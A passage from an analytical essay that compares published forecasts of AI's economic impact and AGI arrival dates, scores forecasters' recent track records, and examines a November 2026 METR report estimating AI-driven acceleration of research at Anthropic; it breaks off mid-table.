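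The model also leaves out advances in robotics and some of the feedback from AI research to further automation. By 2030, AI's contribution to new ideas raises the stock of knowledge by only 0.6%, even in the extreme scenario. Unlike GATE, the model cannot produce explosive growth, so the extreme scenario is not an upper limit.

### Published growth forecasts side by side

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares nine published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade, ranging from 0.1% to 30%. The article attributes this range to different assumptions about which tasks AI can do, how quickly institutions let people use it, and whether it can automate research.

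Some of the numbers are for the United States, while others are for the world or dozens of countries, and they include forecasts of both productivity and output. To put them on one chart, AI Frontiers applied them all to American GDP, used the midpoint of any range, and assumed 2% growth where a source gave only AI's contribution.

Comparing growth estimates that cover different periods can distort the result by a factor of ten. AI Frontiers reports a 25-fold difference between the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71% and Korinek's 18% in an earlier scenario, but Acemoglu's figure is the total gain over ten years, while Korinek's is growth in a single year. In yearly terms, the difference is about 250-fold, or more than 200-fold after subtracting 2 percentage points from Korinek's figure for normal growth.

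The last column of the next table converts some of the estimates to a common measure: output after ten years compared with steady 2% growth, ignoring any extra investment that higher productivity would bring. The estimates come from Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Goldman Sachs, and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Three more figures are from *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), which gives its own, that of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*.

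| | Published figure | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.71% more productivity in ten years | 0.7% higher |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% more output by 2035 | 1.5% higher |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% more world output in ten years | 7% higher |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points more productivity growth a year | 5% to 14% higher |
| Moll and Imas | Growth of 4% to 5% a year | 21% to 34% higher |
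| Amodei | Growth of 10% to 15% a year | 2.1 to 3.3 times as high |
| Aschenbrenner | Growth of 30% a year or more | At least 11 times as high |

These are different kinds of claim, even in the same units. Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe growth that AI could produce, while Moll and Imas give a baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Goldman Sachs could also appear twice, because it separately projects 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or 16% over a decade.

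Only one pair of forecasts in the table comes close to a controlled comparison. As the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out, Acemoglu uses the same formula as Aghion and Bunel, so the 7- to 19-fold difference between their yearly figures comes entirely from their inputs. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect only about 5% of output, so his total implies a saving of about 14% on the work it affects.

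Forecasters can expect similar economic growth and still disagree about almost everything else. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares five scenarios from different authors, one of which is human extinction. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, as expecting growth to stay at 5% a year until that suddenly happens. Moll and Imas also expect growth of up to 5%, because they think the economy will take a long time to absorb very capable AI.

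## Why an expert panel says 2050 and modellers say 2028, and whose forecasts have held up

Forecasts of when AI will match people vary about as widely as forecasts of its effect on growth. In spring 2026, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. A few weeks earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had forecast the Automated Coder (AC) for mid-2028. The panel and Kokotajlo were forecasting different milestones under different conditions, so the 22-year gap is a poor measure of how much they disagree.

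### The forecasts side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters about once a month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the April and May survey. In the survey, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

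| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Condition | Respondents | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AGI, as defined above | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | AI experts | April to May 2026 |
| Expert panel | AGI, as defined above | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 | Superforecasters | April to May 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None on arrival | About 1,800 users | July 2026 |
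| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None on arrival | About 1,900 users | July 2026 |
| AI Impacts | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | None on arrival | 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts | All occupations automatable | 2098 | None on arrival | AI researchers in the same survey | December 2024 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028, later November 2027 | No deliberate slowdown | One modeler | April and August 2026 |

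The Metaculus medians come from the platform's list of AGI questions in late July. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, reports that the February medians for the same two questions were February 2028 for the easier milestone and July 2033 for the harder one. Over five months, the median for the easier milestone moved six months later and the median for the harder one moved nine months earlier. A news story about "the Metaculus date for AGI" could therefore have reported a delay or an advance, depending on which question it used.

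AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest survey in September 2026 but collected the responses in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. Changes in wording can't explain most of that fall, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. About 10% of the 19,874 invitations received a reply. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew names from. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, a sample that represented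 them fully would have given a median earlier than 2042.

The publication Cybernews ran a smaller, much more recent survey of 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. It loosely defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, says that 22.3% think AGI already exists, another 24.3% expect it within two years, and 19.4% expect it in three to five years. The median date is therefore around 2029, 13 years earlier than the AI Impacts median. However, the definition is easier and the respondents had seen almost two more years of progress, and the two surveys don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

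### The chance that AGI doesn't arrive

The panel's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. To remove the condition, multiply:

P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t, if before 2100).

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

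On these figures the experts think AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. Their unconditional median is the year when the middle column reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That value is halfway between those for 2050 and 2065, which puts the median around 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, so their chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%. AI Impacts asked for the year by which HLMI is as likely as not, so its 2042 should be compared with the experts' 2057. The gap between the experts and AI Impacts' respondents is then about 15 years, almost twice the gap between the published dates.

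The multiplication is only approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are each medians across the experts, and the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Expert 2 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Expert 3 | 95% | 80% | 76% |
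| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the members' own combined figures is 30%. With other answers, the same two medians could accompany a combined median above 40%. Multiplying the medians is exact if the members rank in the same order on both questions. Experts who are surest that AGI will arrive probably also tend to expect it sooner, so the error is likely to be smaller than in this example. The institute could remove it by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

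Answers to the AGI question also depend on how people will judge the technology, because panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. A system might meet the definition for years while panelists argue about whether it covers "every" occupation. titotal, the physicist who criticised the *AI 2027* model, had already found a related error in the panel's earlier results. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had reported predictions of what panelists would say as if they were probabilities of the events themselves, and the institute later corrected the error. For example, a forecaster who is certain that progress will be slow would still answer 60% if they expected only 60% of panelists to choose "slow". The AGI question avoids that error because it asks for the probability of a majority, but the forecast date still includes the time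 people need to agree.

### A deliberate slowdown

Kokotajlo's date has a different condition, that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project didn't apply this condition consistently before August 2026. Lifland and colleagues now acknowledge that the project's supplementary materials implied its forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Earlier comparisons between team members may therefore have mixed forecasts that allowed for slowdowns with forecasts that didn't.

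The same arithmetic shows how much Kokotajlo's median depends on the condition that nobody slows down. Under that condition, he gives the AC a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. If there were a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays the AC for decades, his overall median would move to the date by which he currently gives 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. If each month after his median adds less probability than the month before, he reaches 62.5% by about August 2028, so the adjustment adds at most nine months. A forecaster with a longer tail would have to add more, as the panel's move from 2050 to about 2057 shows.

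The panel's question has no such exclusion, so experts who expect regulation or a war to delay AGI will have included that delay in their dates. Removing it would bring 2050 forward by an unknown amount. It would close the whole gap with the modellers' dates only if the experts as a group thought a long, deliberate slowdown was the most likely future.

### Matching the milestones

The panel's AGI is much harder to achieve than an AC, which only has to write software. The AI Futures Project's closest equivalent to the panel's AGI is TED-AI, which matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader of the August update remarked that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, which puts it before the end of February 2029. Comparing the panel's forecast with the one for TED-AI instead of the AC therefore narrows the gap by little more than a year.

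TED-AI is stricter than the panel's milestone in some ways, because the panel's requires only 90th-percentile performance on 90% of tasks. It is easier to meet in other ways, because it doesn't have to be on sale or cost less than five times a salary. The requirement of a commercial release can't explain much of the gap in dates, because companies have lately kept their best systems in-house for months rather than decades. A footnote to the institute's own results makes the comparison less clear, because it describes the milestone as AI that outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. That is close to TED-AI, and panelists who had it in mind would have given later dates.

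Differences in definition can make forecasts look closer than they are. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. It is harder than the panel's AGI on almost any reading, yet AI researchers dated it at least eight years earlier, before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. Matching the milestones would widen that gap. Either the two groups expect different things or the wording of the questions had a large effect. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years for the same definition.

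After these adjustments, the forecasts still differ by at least two decades. Kokotajlo expects AI that beats top experts by early 2029, while the panel's experts expect AI that beats most professionals around 2050 or later. In December 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 94%, and the panel's answers imply about 40%.

Some disagreement would remain in any group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports the panel's first results, found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's median is therefore the middle of a divided group. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same milestone, condition and equations, yet their AC medians are still more than two years apart. When a reader pointed out that the gap was growing relative to the time left,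 Lifland replied that the relative gap isn't the right measure, since medians one day and ten days away would call for much the same preparations. He agreed that the lack of convergence was somewhat concerning.

### Where the paths separate

The same panel survey included forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, which show roughly where the experts disagree with the modelers. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030.

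The experts expected the step from 1.5 to 3.4 hours to take about eight months and the step from 3.4 to eight hours to take three to four years, although the two steps are almost the same size (1.18 and 1.23 doublings). Their forecasts therefore imply that the doubling time will rise from about seven months to between 29 and 39 months. The slowest trend METR has reported, its original estimate, has a doubling time of about seven months. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a smaller slowdown, to between 10 and 20 months per doubling. The public's median forecast for eight hours was 2037.

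Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder (AC) needs an 80% horizon of about 2,000 hours, which is eight doublings from eight hours. At the pace the experts' answers imply, AI would reach that horizon between 2049 and 2056. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from the experts' own 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, AI would reach it in 2032. No panelist is known to have done this calculation, and AGI requires more than long coding tasks. But the calculation suggests that disagreement about the pace of progress after 2026 could produce the panel's date even if everyone agreed on what the milestone requires.

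It is less clear whether the experts expect such an abrupt slowdown. They may expect one because they think money, chips or training data will run short. Or they may have answered the two questions separately, feeling that eight hours is a lot for a machine, without working out the growth rate between their answers.

### One definition for fifteen forecasters

FutureSearch, the forecasting company that supplied inputs to the *AI 2027* forecast, tried a different way of matching the milestones. Its *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts forecasts by 13 researchers and company leaders, FutureSearch itself and the Metaculus community, using a common definition that machines could do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. The chart includes only forecasters who have published at least two precise dates with ranges, to show how each one's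 view changed.

Most of these forecasters moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved theirs later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

These directions are more trustworthy than the dates. If a forecaster keeps the same private definition, converting their forecasts to the shared one adds roughly the same error to every point, so the change between points is preserved. Comparing two people's dates on the chart is riskier, and the chart's author admits that the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The Metaculus question, for example, depends on a few concrete tests, and Sarma and colleagues mention versions that include robotics,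 which goes beyond purely cognitive labor. The sample is also selective. The chart's author prefers these forecasters because he thinks they have the best track records, but he gives no scores. The chart's axis also ends in 2046, before the panel's median.

Restating a forecast can change the statistic as well as the milestone. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) now carries a note that 2027 was the authors' most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put most of the probability after it, because the distribution has a long tail. When the team published new medians in December 2025, some newspapers compared them with 2027 instead of the earlier medians, and so overstated the delay. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed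 since AI 2027*, several also attributed the date shown on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's inputs.

FutureSearch also argues from the chart that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because anyone who expects to move their forecast earlier should do so now. The argument is sound, and it counts against the AI Impacts respondents, whose median has moved earlier in every survey. The forecasts on the chart changed direction in 2025 and 2026, which shows that their revisions were harder to predict.

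### Scores for 2025 and 2026

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) is the broadest scoring of recent forecasts. It compares forecasts from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the *AI 2027* scenario and Todd himself with what happened. Todd is also a member of the expert panel, which supplied many of the forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming competition problems.

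| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026; panel averages well below that | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most panelists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | About 3 hours in spring 2026 |
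| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | Probably September 2026 |

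Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and only company leaders tended to be too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what those leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. He counts three of his own formal forecasts as within his range and two as misses, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred.

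The coding result reflects worst on the panel. The institute collected the panel's LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts for the end of 2026 between November 20 and December 20, 2025, so systems passed the forecast figures within about six weeks, if they hadn't already. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results had outpaced most of the panel's near-term expectations.

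Todd is a little harsh on the panel's forecasts of time horizons. He writes that AI had reached the expected three hours by April. In May, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes, which was above the public's median of three hours but below the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5. Still, the panel's forecast implied very little further progress that year, so it was probably too low. Todd's forecast of six hours looked on track in October.

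The mathematics result is less certain because the claimed solution of a Millennium Prize problem hasn't passed formal review, which could take years. If the solution holds up, it came long before almost anyone expected. The median expert in the panel's first results gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found the same bias among superforecasters. It covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have since been settled. Participants underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated it most.

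But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is a reason to doubt that "almost everyone" was too slow. In the survey Epoch examined, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median was also close on METR's RE-Bench, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some respondents had based their Cybench forecasts on how hard the test looked instead of extending its trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. Forecasters could evidently do well when they looked one year ahead and had a recent trend to extend.

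Todd gives a similar explanation for his own misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise in too straight a line. Early on, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

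Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who expected both slow progress and small economic effects would have been right only about the economic effects.

### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing each prediction with what happened and estimating how fast the world is moving relative to the scenario. In August 2026, it put that pace at 70% to 90%. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, while Kokotajlo notes that it would arrive in early 2028 at 60%.

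Dividing the time the scenario takes to reach the AC by the pace reproduces these dates. Mid-2027 is about 27 months after the scenario's April 2025 release. At a 75% pace, those 27 months cover about 20 months of the story, so the scenario must reach the AC around the end of 2026. At 90% the AC would arrive in February 2027, and at 70% in September 2027. Kokotajlo treated the result as separate evidence and moved his median one month earlier because of it.

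The overall percentage depends on which predictions are included and how the authors average them. They left out some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. Their biggest miss was how much the public would care about AI, which hardly changed in a survey. As readers pointed out, public attention doesn't affect how fast capabilities improve, and leaving it out would have given a faster pace and an earlier AC. Uplift for all AI software research, not just coding, lagged well behind most of the other measures, partly because the authors have since lowered their estimate of its level at the scenario's start.

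Some of the story's events can't be measured as a rate of progress. In mid-2026 the fictional Chinese government merges its AI projects and puts enormous resources behind them, and the authors think they would have heard if that had happened. The leading American company in the story also protects itself against criminal hackers and disloyal staff, and the authors doubt that any real company does. The story was more accurate about the gap between the countries. It put Chinese systems about six months behind American ones, and a comparison based on the capabilities index gives four months.

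Progress at 75% of the forecast pace means that the forecast was too aggressive about the most likely year, but it would also mean that the authors' medians were too late. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder, a somewhat harder milestone than the AC, was 2030, and Jurkovic's was 2028. Nobody can settle this yet, because no AC exists and the calculation assumes that the pace so far will continue.

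### From next year's scores to the date of AGI

Good short-range forecasts are evidence about the pace of progress, which partly determines when AGI arrives. Misjudging that pace could shift a forecast by many years. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores of 97% in 2030, more than four years later, but systems reached 94% in 13 months, about a quarter of that time. If the panel's experts had overestimated the wait for AGI by the same factor, their 24 years would shrink to six, and their conditional median would move from 2050 to 2032.

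That correction would be far too simple, because FrontierMath problems have answers a computer can check, and models improve fastest on such work. The panel's definition of AGI requires mastering every desk job, including those where nobody can quickly judge whether the work is good. Sales and legal work may delay AGI in this sense long after mathematics tests have stopped being hard for models. An expert could accept every score in Todd's table and still defend 2050 on those grounds, though not by citing slow progress on benchmarks.

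The many misses are also fewer independent tests than they seem. Scores in mathematics and coding, time horizons and revenue all rose with the same few systems, and nearly all of them depended on whether the trend since 2024 would continue. Forecasters who expected it to continue now have a good record on a dozen questions. If the trend had ended in 2025, the most cautious forecasters would have looked best in the same table. Tebaldi and Knutti described the same problem for related climate models.

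Even so, the record should count somewhat against the panel. Its experts and superforecasters have adjusted their forecasts only modestly, despite several chances to do so. They rated how much AI will matter by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-point scale where 8 is the technology of a century and 9 that of a millennium. The experts who answered both times raised their average by 0.20 points, and the superforecasters by 0.39. In the same survey, the experts' forecasts for time horizons still assumed a steep slowdown after 2026, even though similar forecasts had just proved too low.

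The modellers' record is better but covers less of what they claim. Lifland and colleagues have roughly tracked revenue, uplift and horizons for 16 months, but that doesn't test how large an uplift an AC needs or how long the step from an AC to TED-AI will take. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and judged none of them especially reliable on AGI, and the forecasts scored since then don't change that for dates decades away. Kokotajlo's forecast will be much easier to check than the panel's. He moved it earlier again in November, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If companies have gone as fast as they could and there is still no AC in April 2030, the outcome will fall in the last 10% of his August range. The experts' figures would still put AGI about 20 years away at that point.

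## The November 2026 METR report and the forecasts that moved with it

Kokotajlo's latest revision followed a study by METR, and several other forecasters shortened their timelines in the same month. On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Until then, the public had relied mainly on AI companies' own surveys and statements. METR saw Anthropic's internal data, though Anthropic kept much of it out of the public version.

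### What METR measured

A small team from METR spent 11 weeks on the study, from mid-August to late October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed training compute, staffing data, employee surveys, and test scores for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared two growth rates:

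acceleration = (AECI points a year since October 2025) / (AECI points a year before October 2025).

The result was a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate. The arbitrary size of an AECI point cancels out in the ratio, but the ratio is only meaningful if a point represents about as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down, which is hard to check.

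Other ways of analyzing the data gave different answers.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise the team) |

The estimate of 1.9 depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express reports that METR had scores for three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that an Anthropic system card, the safety document that comes with a new model, had reported an acceleration of about 1.7, and that adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9.

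That is a large effect for a few models. If progress ran at 1.7 times the old rate for ten months, it would have to run at 2.9 times the old rate for the next two months to average 1.9 for the year. Either Anthropic sped up again in the autumn, or errors in a few scores make it look that way.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. With progress at 1.9 times the old rate, AI's share of the increase is 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, the figure the AI Futures Project also uses. If progress is instead 1.4 times the old rate, the same share gives about 1.3.

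The 80% applies to October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. In one of its calculations, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI's contribution had raised the pace to only 1.2 times the old rate by May. If the total was already 1.9 in May, other causes were adding 0.7 then and only 0.2 by the autumn. Either those causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or the total rose during the year. METR does mention signs that some growth rates have increased further. Outsiders probably most need to check this part of the argument, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

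Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted version, also calculated how much AI must be helping each researcher. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to provide all of the extra growth in effective compute. Let *s* be their normal share of progress and *a* the overall acceleration. Algorithms must then improve

1 + (a − 1) / s

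times as fast as before. If algorithms normally provide half of all progress, doubling the overall pace requires them to improve three times as fast. If they provide two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Kwa's growth rates put the share at about 63%.

Better algorithms require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so quadrupling the work while compute stays on its previous trend only doubles the pace of discovery. The speed-up in researchers' work must therefore be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. The table applies her method to several values of *a*.

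| Acceleration due to AI | Algorithms must improve | Researchers must work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast | 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast | 4.2 to 5.8 times as fast |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 times as fast | 6.3 to 9 times as fast |
| 3 | 4 to 5 times as fast | 16 to 25 times as fast |

Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, and gets 4 to 9. She then raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the pace.

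Users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure that staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra says the 12 matches her 10 surprisingly well. The match is weak evidence, because her method gives anything from about 2 to 25 within METR's own range, and because the 12 comes partly from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

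### Who moved, and how far

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's report. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029, and he too now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027. The project's forecasters' individual estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress by much.

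The next table compares them with three other forecasters who commented in November.

| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | SAR median of 2027 | METR's report |
| Kokotajlo | SAR probably in 2027 | METR's report |
| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds | METR's report |
| Paul Christiano | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | AI's progress over the past year, especially in mathematics |
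| Mowshowitz | SAR in 2027 slightly less likely than not | What AI companies had already said, with METR as confirmation |

Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest single reason they changed their forecast. Cotra calls the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, but she presents her one-year date as a naive extrapolation, not her median.

Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, relies more on other evidence. In Patel's podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026), he forecasts superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, assuming nobody slows down. In a lecture reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced a bigger surge of advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade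 had seen, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and needs more compute, but pointed out that it also gets far more money and attention. In October, before METR published, he had told journalists that humans would soon find much of AI development extremely hard to follow.

Mowshowitz revised his forecast only slightly. He thinks METR confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and that anyone who was surprised had not taken the companies seriously.

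Some people also changed their forecasts because others had. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, writes that he was already shortening his timelines because of recent events and that Christiano's interview led him to shorten them further.

METR's report didn't persuade everyone that superintelligence is close. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded for the same podcast, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agree that this isn't a huge difference in probability, but a difference of that size can put two medians more than a decade apart. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. The milestones aren't identical, but most of the 13-year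 gap probably comes from what each expects if there is no explosion soon.

### How AI Futures turned the report into dates

The AI Futures Project's own model had not predicted METR's result. Even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, which were the most aggressive, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Such a mismatch can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong.

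Suppose, for illustration, that METR would report a result like this 80% of the time if the true figure were at least 1.7. If it would also do so 10% of the time when the true figure is lower, a forecaster who starts at 4% should move to

0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

If false alarms happen only 2% of the time, the answer is 63%. How far to move a forecast therefore depends heavily on how often a study like METR's would be wrong, and the public can't easily judge that without the redacted evidence.

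Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the SAR.

| Method | SAR date | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | For July, no meaningful automation a year ago; for December, self-reported uplift |
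| Anthropic's levels of automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's chart of its own R&D tasks |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | Better software alone being enough for an explosion |
| Growth in labor uplift | Mid-2028 | Self-reported uplift |

The dates are close together, but the methods use much the same evidence. METR's estimate, staff reports and the automation chart all come from inside Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, or its scores overstate what the models can do, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

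The earliest date also requires a level of AI research taste that other tests call into question. In the runs that match METR's estimate, AI usually had better research taste in September 2026 than in the straight-line method, and in the median case it matched a median researcher. But in METR's other November study, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Anthropic's internal models may be better, and the two comparisons aren't the same, but AI that chooses experiments as well as a typical researcher should be able to design at least a few useful tests. When the team also required the runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the dates became later.

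Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. The reason matters for the new dates. If AI is more capable than the model assumed, an SAR is closer. But if AI is only more helpful at a given level of ability, the current acceleration is weaker evidence about how soon it can replace researchers.

They also calculate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August, they had judged progress to be slower than in the scenario. The reversal is probably due as much to their replacing their own estimate with METR's new one as to anything that happened in those three months.

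### How many forecasts this makes

Early dates from five well-known people count as five separate pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent. The more correlated their errors are, the less evidence the five dates provide together.

Suppose *n* people forecast the same quantity. Each error has variance *v*, and any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average forecast is then

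[n v + n(n − 1) r v] / n² = v [1 + (n − 1) r] / n.

The average of N independent forecasts would have a variance of v / N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasts:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1) r).

| Correlation | 5 forecasts count as | 20 forecasts count as | Limit for any number |
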